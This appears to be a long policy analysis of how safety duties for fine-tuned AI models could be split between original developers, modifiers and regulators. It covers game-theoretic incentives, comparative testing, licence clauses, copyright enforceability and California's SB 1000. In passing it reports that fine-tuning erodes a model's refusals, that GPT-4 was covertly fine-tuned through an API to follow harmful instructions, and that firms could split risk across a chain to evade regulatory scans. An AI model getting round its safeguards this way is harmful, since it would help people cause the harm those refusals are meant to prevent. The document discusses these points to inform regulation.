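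Risk-based tests are harder to evade by dividing up compute, but a group of companies can also divide up the risk. For example, one company might train a model on chemistry papers, and its scan shows little risk because the model still refuses dangerous requests. A second company trains that version on harmless office correspondence, which also erodes its refusals. A third connects it to laboratory ordering software without changing any weights. Each scan compares the result only with the model that company received, so each shows a modest change. Under the criteria of Williams and colleagues, a regulator would at least consider how dangerous the final product is, but would then have to decide which company is responsible, and the company whose change pushed the risk past the limit may have contributed least.

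The Commission has already taken a firmer position on AI systems. To prevent circumvention, its draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems treat connected systems as one when their combined purpose is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Nothing comparable exists for models. The closest equivalent would be to add up compute and changes in risk along the whole chain and hold whoever releases the latest version responsible for the total. That would stop the three companies, but it would also make an honest modifier at the end of a long chain responsible for the work of strangers, often without having any record of what they did.

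## Dividing safety duties between the original developer and those who modify its model

A clear rule on who counts as a model's provider would still leave open who should do which safety work. In the running example, the developer knows how it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the hospital knows which doses would harm its patients. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that policy works better the more precisely policymakers can identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. A fine-tuned model often has two such actors, and a duty on one can change how much effort the other makes.

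### Three options for a regulator

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. A government can regulate modifiers directly, make original developers manage the risk that modifications create, or rely on guidance and existing law without adding new regulation. It can also combine these approaches.

Placing duties directly on modifiers would let a regulator act against a reckless one without waiting for the original developer. The duties could be fairly light. A modifier might have to add its changes to the developer's documentation, or avoid training on material about chemical and biological weapons. It might also have to show that its version stays within the original's "safety case", the structured argument a developer makes that its model is acceptably safe. With even a simple register, the authorities would know who modifies models and for what purpose, and well-meaning modifiers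 would learn what the authorities expect.

The case against giving modifiers safety duties is that there are many of them and some can do little to make a model safer. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and about half of the technology start-ups that became "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion) in 2024 were AI companies. Some modifiers would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check. Williams and colleagues also worry that the quality of expert work such as safety cases would fall if many more firms had to do it. A modifier with only network access to a model may be unable to find faults in it, let alone repair them.

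Original developers are fewer and richer than those who modify their models. Many say they already do part of what the second option would demand, by monitoring customers' use, limiting fine-tuning, and leaving a margin in their tests for capabilities that others may add later. Regulation would extend these practices to developers that have not adopted them. Hacker and Holweg add an economic reason, the "least-cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the original developer fixes a fault, its customers do not each have to work around it.

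But a developer cannot foresee every modification, and a regulator with power only over original developers could not act against a modifier who made a model dangerous. A developer barred from training on certain data, for example, could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on it. Developers held responsible for their customers' changes also have a reason to forbid all changes, or to store customers' conversations for long periods. Most of the measures become impractical once a developer has published the weights. They can also fail on hosted models. Researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions.

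The third option relies partly on tort law, the civil law of wrongful harm, which already requires everyone to take reasonable care. It can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, and it costs careful firms little until somebody gets hurt. However, an injured patient would have to show what went wrong inside a model that only its makers can examine. Voluntary guidance is quick to issue and lets a government test requirements before making them compulsory. Courts might also treat it as a measure of reasonable care, which would give it some legal weight, but many small modifiers would probably never read it.

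Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. When governments regulate original developers, they should require these developers to consider in their risk assessments how others might modify the model, identify which changes would raise the risk too far, and guard against those changes where feasible. Meanwhile, governments should investigate whether harms come from modified models, and impose duties on some modifiers if enough harms do.

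For that last step the same authors sketch a test with three questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier owes nothing.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
3. If it did not, does it have other reasons to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable? The developer might have warned against that kind of change, for instance, or the new version might be much more capable in a dangerous field.

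A modifier covered by the second or third question would register with the authority and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken measures to reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers might be exempt if the original developer has shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even with its safeguards removed.

The test works well for someone who strips out refusals on purpose, but poorly for the hospital, which may have weakened the model's refusals without knowing it. The hospital acquires duties if it tests its version and finds a problem, but if it never tests, it can truthfully say that it had no reason to worry. A general warning from the developer that any fine-tuning may weaken refusals would bring the hospital within the third question, along with every other customer. The rules for original developers could close this gap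 by requiring someone to test each version, whatever the modifier knew.

### What drug, aircraft and chemical rules offer

Regulators in other industries have dealt with modified products for decades. Williams and colleagues describe several of these regulators' methods and suggest how they might apply to AI.

A company that makes a generic drug must show that its product is equivalent to the original. The US regulator, for example, requires the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator but needs approval for major ones. Similarly, anyone who modifies an AI model could be required to show that the modified version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original.

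But a generic manufacturer is trying to copy a drug, whereas the hospital fine-tunes the model to change its behaviour. Equivalence would have to cover the model's refusals but not its summaries, and somebody would have to decide which other behaviours it should cover. Drug regulators also start from an original they have approved. Neither the EU nor California approves models before release, so a modified model could match its original and still be unsafe.

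Aviation rules are a closer analogy. An aircraft needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to add winglets, upturned wing tips that save fuel, needs a supplemental certificate, which requires testing how the new part affects the whole aircraft. This principle applies well to fine-tuning, where the whole model needs testing, not just the new data.

Aviation regulators also treat minor changes more lightly than major ones, but the comparison with AI fails on this point. A change to an aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance, strength or reliability, and engineers can usually calculate these effects in advance. Nobody can reliably predict from the training data whether fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals. A regulator could therefore sort AI modifications into minor and major only after testing, when the modifier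 has already done much of the work that a lighter procedure is meant to avoid.

Suppliers of chemicals and food have duties that extend further down the supply chain. EU sellers of chemicals that can be used to make bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious or unusually large purchases. US makers of food additives must give directions for safe use. EU food businesses must be able to name the supplier and the buyer of each product, so that authorities can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions.

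A developer that hosts its model can copy nearly all of this. It can verify that the hospital is real, state the limits of safe use and record which version the hospital fine-tuned. The comparison with fertiliser fails for published weights. A large fertiliser order is suspicious because each bomb uses up more of it, but a model downloaded once can be used any number of times. Tracing also depends on records at every step of the supply chain, and many published models lack them.

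### How a rule for one firm can lower the effort of another

Choosing whether to regulate developers or modifiers is complicated because each reacts to the other's duties. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analysed these reactions with game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In their game, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the original developer, the modifier or both. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. The modifier sees the result and adds its own investment. Finally, the two share the revenue, which depends on the finished product. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing.

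A simplified version with safety alone shows the mechanism. Let *a* be the safety that the developer adds, *b* the safety that the modifier adds, and *T* = *a* + *b* the total. Each firm earns 2 for every unit of total safety, because buyers pay more for a safer product, and pays the square of what it adds itself:

developer's profit = 2*T* − *a*²

modifier's profit = 2*T* − *b*²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The extra revenue per unit is 2 and the extra cost is twice the amount the firm has already added, so each firm stops at 1 unit. Total safety is 2, and each firm earns 4 − 1 = 3.

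Now suppose a rule makes the modifier alone responsible for bringing the total to 1.9, slightly below the 2 that the firms already reach. The developer knows that the total will be 1.9 even if it does nothing. By adding nothing, it loses 0.2 in revenue but saves its whole cost of 1, so its profit rises to 3.8. The modifier must supply all 1.9 units at a cost of 3.61, leaving a profit of 0.19. That is enough to keep it in the market, but the product is less safe than without the rule.

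| Rule | Developer adds | Modifier adds | Total safety | Developer earns | Modifier earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Modifier must ensure a total of 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Modifier must ensure a total of 2.4 | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Developer must add 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Developer must add 1.2 and the total must reach 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

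In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the modifier lowers safety. Below 1.5 nothing changes, because the developer would lose too much revenue by withdrawing. Above 2 the rule raises safety, but the developer adds just enough to keep the modifier from giving up and takes all the profit. A real hospital or start-up in the modifier's position might well drop the project.

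In the last row of the table, both firms add 1.2 and everyone does better than with no regulation. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this, because the modifier moves last. Once the developer has added 1.2, the modifier earns 3.4 by adding 1 but only 3.36 by adding the promised 1.2. If the modifier adds only 1, the developer earns 2.96, less than the 3 it gets with no agreement, so it does not add the extra 0.2 in the first place. A rule that binds both firms prevents the modifier from adding less than it promised. Economists call this a commitment device, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

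A token duty on the developer would not be enough. If the developer had to add 0.3 and the modifier had to ensure a total of 1.9, the developer would add only 0.3 and earn 3.71, and the total would be 1.9. In this example, the developer gains from the modifier's duty unless its own minimum reaches about 0.9, nearly what it would add voluntarily.

The results hold well beyond these numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs rise with the square of the effort and each firm gets a share of the revenue, some weak rule aimed at the modifier alone always backfires. A weak rule sets a minimum no higher than the safety the firms would reach anyway. The range of minimums that backfire is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. With the same kind of costs, requiring both firms to meet some minimum slightly above what they would reach anyway always leaves both better off.

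The revised version extends the backfiring result to a game with safety and performance, provided the market would lead each firm to invest in both. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 variants by computer and found that rules can still backfire when the firms choose how to split the revenue. Rules aimed only at the original developer did not backfire.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer criticises debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent harm, and proposes asking what each firm needs to contribute to a product. This is a fair objection to a simple reading of LawAI's principle. The hospital may be the best judge of drug doses, but if it alone must guarantee the product's safety, the developer has less reason to build refusals that last.

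Laufer also writes that the game does not measure any existing law. It shows how firms might react, not how often they do. Several of its assumptions matter for AI.

The game includes only the safety that buyers pay for. In the example, the two firms together would do best at a total safety of 4, with each adding 2 and earning 4. If each unit of safety also spared outsiders harm worth 2, which no buyer notices, the best total counting that harm would be 6. Each firm would then earn 3, the same as without regulation. The firms would welcome rules that took them to 4 and would probably resist anything stricter, so industry support for a standard doesn't prove that the standard is high enough.

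If buyers did not care about safety, the firms would add none without regulation, so a weak rule on modifiers could not backfire by causing them to cut voluntary safety work. Buyers may care less about rare but severe dangers, such as help with weapons, than about the reliability of a clinical summary, which a hospital does pay for. For those dangers, even a modest duty on modifiers could be an improvement.

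Laufer and colleagues also assume that the modifier can only add safety, though they acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can destroy it. In the example, if the modifier's training wiped out half of whatever the developer had added, the developer would get half the return on its effort and add only 0.5, of which 0.25 would survive. The unregulated total would fall from 2 to 1.25. Fragile safeguards therefore reduce safety both because some are lost in fine-tuning and because the developer has less reason to invest in them.

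The game describes the hospital's case much better than the stranger's. The hospital pays the developer, so the developer cares how the finished product sells. A developer gets no direct revenue from a stranger's free fork, and the proof does not cover that case. A developer with thousands of customers also has less to gain by cutting back in response to a rule that binds only hospitals, since it would lose sales everywhere else.

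Within those limits, the study gives a good reason to put substantial duties on both parties. It does not identify the duties, because it treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure perfectly, whereas in practice somebody has to run tests to assess safety.

### Testing the original and the modified version together

Hacker and Holweg propose federated compliance, in which several parties each do part of the testing. The developer tests the original model on standard benchmarks and publishes the results with the known risks. The modifier tests its own version in the setting where people will use it. Someone then runs the same tests on both versions and analyses the differences.

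Suppose the hospital and the developer agree on 1,000 requests that a safe model should decline or refer to a clinician. The original model mishandles 20 of them (2%) and the hospital's version mishandles 90 (9%). The standard error of that difference, a measure of how much it might vary by chance, is about one percentage point, so a gap of seven points is almost certainly real. With only 50 requests, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. Finding nothing alarming in a few dozen prompts is therefore weak evidence that the hospital's version is as safe as the original.

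Comparing the original model with the modified one also helps determine who is responsible. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses whether people qualify for car insurance and discriminates against some of them. If the original model also discriminates, they hold its provider responsible. If the discrimination appears only after fine-tuning, they place the fault with the modifier and its data. If both contributed, both may be responsible.

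This works when the modifier has introduced something bad, but it is less fair to the hospital, whose letters contained nothing harmful. The refusals probably weakened because the original safety training was shallow, which only the developer could have corrected. The comparison would still attribute the whole seven-point rise to the hospital, because it is good evidence of when a fault arose but weaker evidence of who could have prevented it.

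The developer could supply the missing evidence by fine-tuning the model on a few ordinary datasets before release and publishing how much less safe it becomes. If harmless medical text typically raises the failure rate by six or seven points, the hospital's result reflects the original design, but if the usual rise is half a point, someone should look closely at the hospital's data. These tests would fit easily into the risk assessments that Williams and colleagues want from original developers. Some developers already test how their models behave with added tools and scaffolding.

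Comparative testing also needs a copy of the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified reference versions, and a second register where modifiers record the main features of their versions. They consider the storage feasible because each model takes up gigabytes to terabytes. A developer that did not take part could face a legal presumption that its model was at fault, which it could rebut by confidentially showing evidence to a neutral third party.

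For open-weight models, such a repository seems useful and nearly risk-free because the weights are already public. For a leading hosted model, it would create another place from which someone could steal the weights. It would be safer for the developer to keep each old version running long enough for customers and investigators to test against it.

For small firms that mainly customise existing models, Hacker and Holweg propose a lighter procedure: consequence scanning, established codes of conduct and template-based documentation. None of these replaces comparative testing. If the developer hosts the model, it could run the comparison as part of its fine-tuning service, since it holds both versions and already has the tests. A small firm working on downloaded weights has no such help unless the developer publishes an easy-to-run test set.

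### What each side needs to tell the other

The hospital cannot choose sensible tests unless it knows what the developer tried to prevent. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers state which modifications they prohibit, suggest ways to test a modified model, label versions clearly, and tell a modifier when its changes appear to have raised the risk. They also advise modifiers to choose only models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports. If enough modifiers followed this advice, developers would have a commercial reason to do both.

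The developer, in turn, needs the hospital to report what it changed, how the new version performed on the safety tests and what went wrong in use. Only the developer hears from many customers. If refusals weaken after a hospital trains the model on discharge letters, that hospital may think it made a mistake, but a developer that receives five such reports can warn every hospital and repair the model.

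The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them, with an exemption for many free open-source models, but it gives modifiers no general duty to inform the original developer. Orrick points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the Commission's template for summarising training data come with forms that ask for information about fine-tuned versions. If the original provider stays responsible for versions below the compute threshold, it may have to describe changes that nobody is obliged to tell it about. Orrick advises developers to obtain the information by contract, though this helps only with modifiers who have signed one.

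Neither side can share everything. The hospital must not send its patients' letters to a software company, but it can report how many it used, what kind of text they contain and how the model scored afterwards. It can also describe a serious incident without naming the patient. The developer has reason to keep some test questions secret, because a modifier could train its model to pass a published test without making it safer. The developer can run those questions itself and return only the scores.

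A duty to report only serious incidents and any marked loss of safety in testing would give developers most of what they need and demand very little of an honest modifier. A duty to report every modification would overwhelm developers with notices about trivial changes. Bad test results should not bring automatic penalties, or modifiers will again have a reason not to test.

### Matching duties to knowledge and means

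*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, is the most detailed attempt to assign safety measures to particular actors. It lists 15 measures and the kinds of organisation that could take them. The report came out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with the software site GitHub in April 2024.

Srikumar and colleagues use the example of sexual images made without a person's consent to show why one actor can rarely prevent harm alone. The original developer can screen its training data, and both it and the modifier can add filters. A model-sharing site can remove models built to make such images, an app developer can detect the images and let users report them, and a social network can limit their spread. Srikumar and colleagues also warn that with so many parties involved, no one may take responsibility.

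One way to prevent that is to assign each duty to a party that can carry it out, and to require whoever has the necessary knowledge to share it. The table applies this to the running example. The last two columns differ because the developer loses most of its means of carrying out these duties once it publishes the weights.

| Duty | Who has the knowledge | Who can act on a hosted model | Who can act on published weights |
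|---|---|---|---|
| Build refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning, and measure how well they do | Developer | Developer | Developer, before release only |
| Say which modifications are dangerous, and supply tests with the original's scores | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Check who is fine-tuning the model and on what data | Modifier knows its data; developer knows the warning signs | Developer | Modifier, for its own data; nobody can check every downloader |
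| Compare the modified version with the original for lost safeguards | Developer knows the tests; modifier knows what it changed | Developer, which shares the scores with the modifier | Modifier, with the developer's published tests |
| Test the product in its real setting, such as drug doses on a ward | Modifier | Modifier | Modifier |
| Keep documents up to date and limit the model's access to other systems | Modifier | Modifier | Modifier |
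| Report serious incidents and marked losses of safety | Modifier, and the developer through its logs | Modifier to developer; developer to other customers | Modifier, if it can be reached; developer by public notice |
| Keep the original version available for comparison | Developer | Developer | Developer or model-sharing site |
| Take down a dangerous published version | Whoever finds it | Developer, by closing access | Model-sharing site, for its own copy |
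| Set minimum duties for both sides and check that neither leaves the work to the other | Regulator, with information from both | Regulator | Regulator, for parties it can identify |

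## Writing licences and contracts that bind later modifiers

Where no law assigns these duties, the developer has to write them into an agreement. It can sign a contract, an exchange of promises, with the hospital. For people who download its weights, it relies mainly on a licence, which permits something the owner could otherwise forbid. One document often serves as both, but its contract terms bind only the people who agreed to them, and its licence terms have force only if the developer owns something that others need permission to copy.

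### Drafting the clauses

The wording of the rule on permitted uses can determine whether the hospital may run its tool at all. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) collects terms that developers used in 2023 and 2024, including several on medical advice. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion banned using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". It belongs to the OpenRAIL family of licences, which add use restrictions to open weights. Meta's policy for its Llama 2 models banned the unlicensed practice of medicine and other professions. OpenAI banned tailored medical advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the customer disclosed that AI had helped.

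A tool that interprets test results for a discharge summary would breach the OpenRAIL wording even if a doctor checked every line, whereas OpenAI's wording would allow it with that check. OpenAI's wording suits a safety rule better because it specifies what the hospital has to do.

A testing clause should name the test, the pass mark and the person who runs it. In the earlier example, the original model mishandled 20 of 1,000 agreed requests. The contract could allow the hospital to use a new version only if it mishandles no more than 30 of the 1,000. A version as safe as the original would fail by bad luck about 1% of the time, and a version that mishandles 4% of such requests in the long run would pass about 6% of the time. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it retrains the model or connects it to another system.

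A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same rules on the next recipient. Laufer and colleagues quote part of the licence for Google's Gemma models, under which modifiers must give "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives a copy" of the agreement. Providing a copy informs recipients of the rules but doesn't prove that they accepted them. A stronger clause would forbid distribution unless each recipient first accepts the terms, for instance by clicking through them before downloading. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also requires the name of a derivative model to begin with "Llama", which makes derivatives easier to find.

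The contract's incident-reporting clause needs a trigger, a deadline and a named contact. The hospital might have to tell the developer within 72 hours about a serious incident or a failed safety test. In return, the developer should promise not to treat a prompt report as a breach.

Audit rights also conflict with confidentiality. A developer that hosts the model can monitor its use, but Henderson and Lemley warn that this may mean reading confidential material. The contract could let the developer see test scores, a description of the training data and a list of connected systems, and leave anything more sensitive to an independent auditor.

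If the termination clause only lets the developer end the contract, the developer will hesitate to use it over anything short of a disaster, because patients depend on the model. A better clause lets the developer suspend a modified version at once while the hospital returns to the unmodified model. The hospital then has a fixed period to repair the fault, and the contract ends only if the repair fails.

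Some duties have to continue after the contract ends. The hospital should delete any weights it holds, keep its test records for a stated number of years and report incidents that come to light later. The contract should list these duties, because most promises about future conduct otherwise lapse when it ends.

A licence for published weights could contain all these clauses, but several would have little effect. The developer cannot audit users it cannot identify, and ending a user's licence does not stop their copy from running.

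### Open-weight licences and hosted terms compared

The table compares terms for two families of open-weight models with OpenAI's terms for its hosted models. The wording dates from 2023 to 2025, and developers revise it often.

| | Llama (download) | Gemma (download) | OpenAI's models (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs and rival models | Llama 2: no use "to improve any other large language model"; Meta dropped this for Llama 3.1 | Google claims no rights in outputs | Users own outputs but may not use them "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
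| Example of a use restriction | No unlicensed practice of medicine, law or finance | No sexually explicit content made for pornography | No tailored medical advice without professional review |
| What a modifier must pass on | Llama 3.1: a name beginning with "Llama" | A copy of the agreement | The customer has no weights to pass on |
| What the developer can do about a breach | Ask a site to remove a copy, or sue | Ask a site to remove a copy, or sue | Close the account |

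The written restrictions look fairly similar, but only the hosted service can easily act on a breach. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the account of a developer whose bot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. It cited its usage policies and didn't need to go to court.

Developers had not backed every written rule with a technical safeguard. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even where the terms banned such advice without supervision. For those uses, the terms were the only safeguard, so protection depended on enforcing them.

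### One restriction through three transfers

Suppose the developer's download licence forbids anyone to distribute a version of the model that no longer refers patients' questions about drug doses to a clinician. The licence also requires everyone who shares the model to pass on the same terms.

A start-up clicks to accept the licence and downloads the weights. It removes the referrals and publishes its version under a permissive licence, which allows almost any use as long as the user credits the source. The stranger with the username downloads this version, improves it and posts a fork. A company that sells software to clinics then builds a product on the fork.

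The start-up has broken its contract with the developer, both by removing the referrals and by failing to pass on the terms. The stranger has no contract with the developer and may never have seen its rule. The software company is easy to find and has money, but it never agreed to anything either. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of service can bind at most the parties who deal with the AI company.

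Copyright could close this gap, because it binds people who have not agreed to any contract. Anyone who copies a protected work needs permission, and the start-up could not give away rights it did not have. If copyright protects the weights, the stranger and the software company have both copied them without a valid licence.

| Transfer | Contract with the developer | If copyright protects the weights | If copyright does not protect them |
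|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to start-up | Yes, by clicking to accept | Infringement as well as breach of contract | Breach of contract, if a court will enforce the term |
| Start-up to stranger | None | Infringement by the stranger | No licence claim against the stranger |
| Stranger to software company | None | Infringement by the company | No licence claim against the company |

Even with copyright, the wording of the licence can affect whether the owner can sue for infringement. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from covenants, which are separate promises. The owner can sue for copyright infringement only over a broken condition. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source software licence as enforceable conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that, for infringement, the broken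 term must be linked to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

Distribution is one of those rights, so a rule about which versions people may distribute has a good chance of counting as a condition, while a rule about what a clinic may ask the model probably does not. The developer should therefore write "you may distribute modified copies only if they keep the referrals" rather than "you agree to keep the referrals".

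Similarly, if a customer posts a hosted model's answers online and a rival trains on them, the rival has not accepted the developer's terms.

### Why many of these terms may be unenforceable

Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights probably have no copyright protection in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office will not register material that a machine produced without a person's creative control. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. The Copyright Office has compared people who write prompts to clients instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits developers too. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

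Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can hardly read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because nobody wrote them, whereas object code is a translation of a program that somebody wrote.

They also doubt that developers can claim copyright through the training data. Developers scrape most of it from the web, own little of it and filter it largely by automated means. A developer could argue that its model stores copies of text it owns, but that would help the writers and publishers who are suing AI companies on the theory that models store copies of their work.

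Without copyright, the developer still has its contract with the start-up, but that may be unenforceable too. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts in some parts of the country refuse to enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because they also conflict with antitrust law and with rules against misusing copyright.

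The argument is much weaker for hosted models. The hospital is paying for a running service, and the developer can stop providing it no matter who owns the weights. The argument also mainly concerns US law. Scholars have raised similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and EU law, but the EU has a separate right protecting databases that a developer could try to rely on.

A company may also obey terms that it could defeat in court. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, describe how Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a legal search start-up, over its training data. The cost of its defence forced ROSS to shut down long before a final judgment. The software company in the example has customers to reassure and would probably rather replace the fork than pay for a test case, whereas the stranger has little reason to care. Terms that may not hold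 up in court are therefore most useful against established companies, which are also the most likely to respond to a polite request.

There are few known cases of enforcement against modifiers. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Almost all licences for open image models prohibited making sexual images of people without their consent, but many people used the models to do this. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used the models this way, but the suit was brought under state law, and the models' developers took no part.

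Meta came closest to enforcing a licence. In 2023, it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted its Llama weights. The weights spread anyway, some recipients contested the notices, and Meta eventually gave up.

Recent copyright rulings do little to settle whether anyone needs a developer's permission to copy its model, because most of the litigation concerns what the developer may copy to make one. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, a federal judge in California held in 2025 that training on books was fair use.

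Henderson and Lemley think some of these terms should fail because they discourage honest research and restrict competition. The image service Midjourney, for instance, warned users who infringed someone's intellectual property that it would "come find You" and collect the money. It dropped the wording after objections from researchers who were testing such models for infringement. Henderson and Lemley concede that developers would lose one of their few tools against misuse if the terms failed. They advise legislators to ban harmful uses directly and developers to put more effort into technical measures.

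Policymakers have reason to take that advice seriously, since developers have presented licence terms to governments as safeguards. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta pointed to the uses its Llama 2 policy prohibited.

### How restrictions disappear between Hugging Face and GitHub

Jewitt and colleagues measured how often licence terms survive when a model becomes part of an application. They call the gradual loss of these terms "license drift". They gathered records of 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face up to 22 April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". An automated check confirmed that each program ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment, and another tool read the licence files in each project. In total,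 they linked 136,375 projects to the 6,999 models they used.

Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the model's licence terms by the researchers' rules, nearly always because the application had a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. Only 0.4% of links from models with an AI-specific licence, the type that usually contains safety restrictions, led to an application that also had one. The figure was 6.7% for non-commercial licences and 25.3% for copyleft licences, which require modified versions to carry the same licence.

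The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which licences the researchers counted as compatible. The rate falls to 3.2% with the European Commission's compatibility table and to 1.1% with the table from an earlier study. Neither table covers the use restrictions in AI-specific licences. Jewitt and colleagues added rules for these, reading AI licences as generally requiring an application to include the original terms even if its own code has a different licence. Moves from an AI-specific to a permissive licence account for 84.9% of the conflicts they found. Without those moves, the rate would be about 5.3%.

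The study probably overstates the number of real breaches. Many programs contain only a line of code that fetches a model from its maker's page on Hugging Face. The developer of such a program has arguably not distributed the model, and the user may still have to accept the maker's terms before downloading it. The study is better evidence that someone who reads only the application's licence will usually not learn of the model's restrictions, such as a ban on using it to give unsupervised medical advice.

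Much of the loss looks like carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests compatible licences, and it found at least one for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and applications. A model-sharing site could do something similar by automatically copying a parent model's terms to each derivative users upload.

Copyleft's better record also suggests that developers are more likely to keep terms they recognise. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face, far more than most programmers will read. A central authority that wants a safety term to survive several transfers would do better to agree on one short standard text with other developers than to draft its own. Developers might still drop the standard term, since Laufer and colleagues interpret the drift as a sign that the pull toward openness is stronger than developers' fear of being sued.

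### A duty that does not depend on the licence

California has tried both approaches in its rules for marking AI-generated images, video and audio. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* contains the original rule, which worked through the licence. A company that licensed out its AI system had to require its licensees by contract to keep the system able to mark its output. If the company learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

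In June 2026, GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs in opposing SB 1000, a bill that would have kept a requirement to revoke licences. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that people build on shared code because nobody can withdraw it. They asked legislators to accept notifying later users of good practice instead.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that the coalition had misdescribed the licences. Copyleft licences end automatically when someone violates them, and permissive ones let anyone who redistributes the software add terms. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, was closer to the coalition, arguing that a developer's duties should match its actual knowledge and control, and that openly licensed software gives its users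 lasting permission.

If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright doesn't protect model weights, the dispute over revocation matters less than both sides assumed, because people never needed a licence to use the weights.

The version of SB 1000 that became law on 30 September 2026 mostly avoids the problem. According to the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the company must tell licensees about their legal duties when it grants the licence. If the company learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice must repair the system or stop using and sharing it, and must report within 96 hours which it has done. If the company receives no satisfactory report, it must inform the state's attorney general.

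The licensee's duty to repair or stop comes from the statute, so it applies whether or not the weights have copyright protection. The law does not require the company to monitor licensees, but the company's own duty to act depends on what it knows. A company whose licence gives it broad audit rights may therefore acquire duties that it would have avoided by learning less about its licensees.

In the three-transfer example, this procedure would reach the start-up if the model generated images. It would miss the stranger, whom nobody can identify. The software company is identifiable, but it may not count as the developer's licensee because it got the model from the stranger. The company could still have its own duties. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), the amendment removed a threshold of one million monthly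 users, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

These rules do not cover the hospital's text model. A legislature could use the same procedure for safety, with a failed safety test in place of a missing mark, but it would first have to specify the test.

### What a use restriction costs

A developer that adds use restrictions to a licence usually can't call its model open source, because an open-source licence lets people use, study, modify and share the software for any purpose. Some companies will avoid a model whose developer could later accuse them of a prohibited use. They may choose a less restricted rival instead, in which case the first developer's terms don't apply to them.

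In the EU, the choice of licence also affects whether a provider qualifies for the open-source exemption from documentation and from appointing a representative. According to the European Commission, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must offer the model free of charge and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. A provider whose licence bans a broad list of uses could lose this exemption. It is unclear from the Commission's Q&A page whether a single narrow safety restriction would have the same effect.

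The exemption never covers models with systemic risk, so the developer in the worked example loses nothing under this rule by adding restrictions. If providers of smaller general-purpose models add restrictions, they would have to write documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and perhaps pay for a representative, in return for terms that a court might not enforce.

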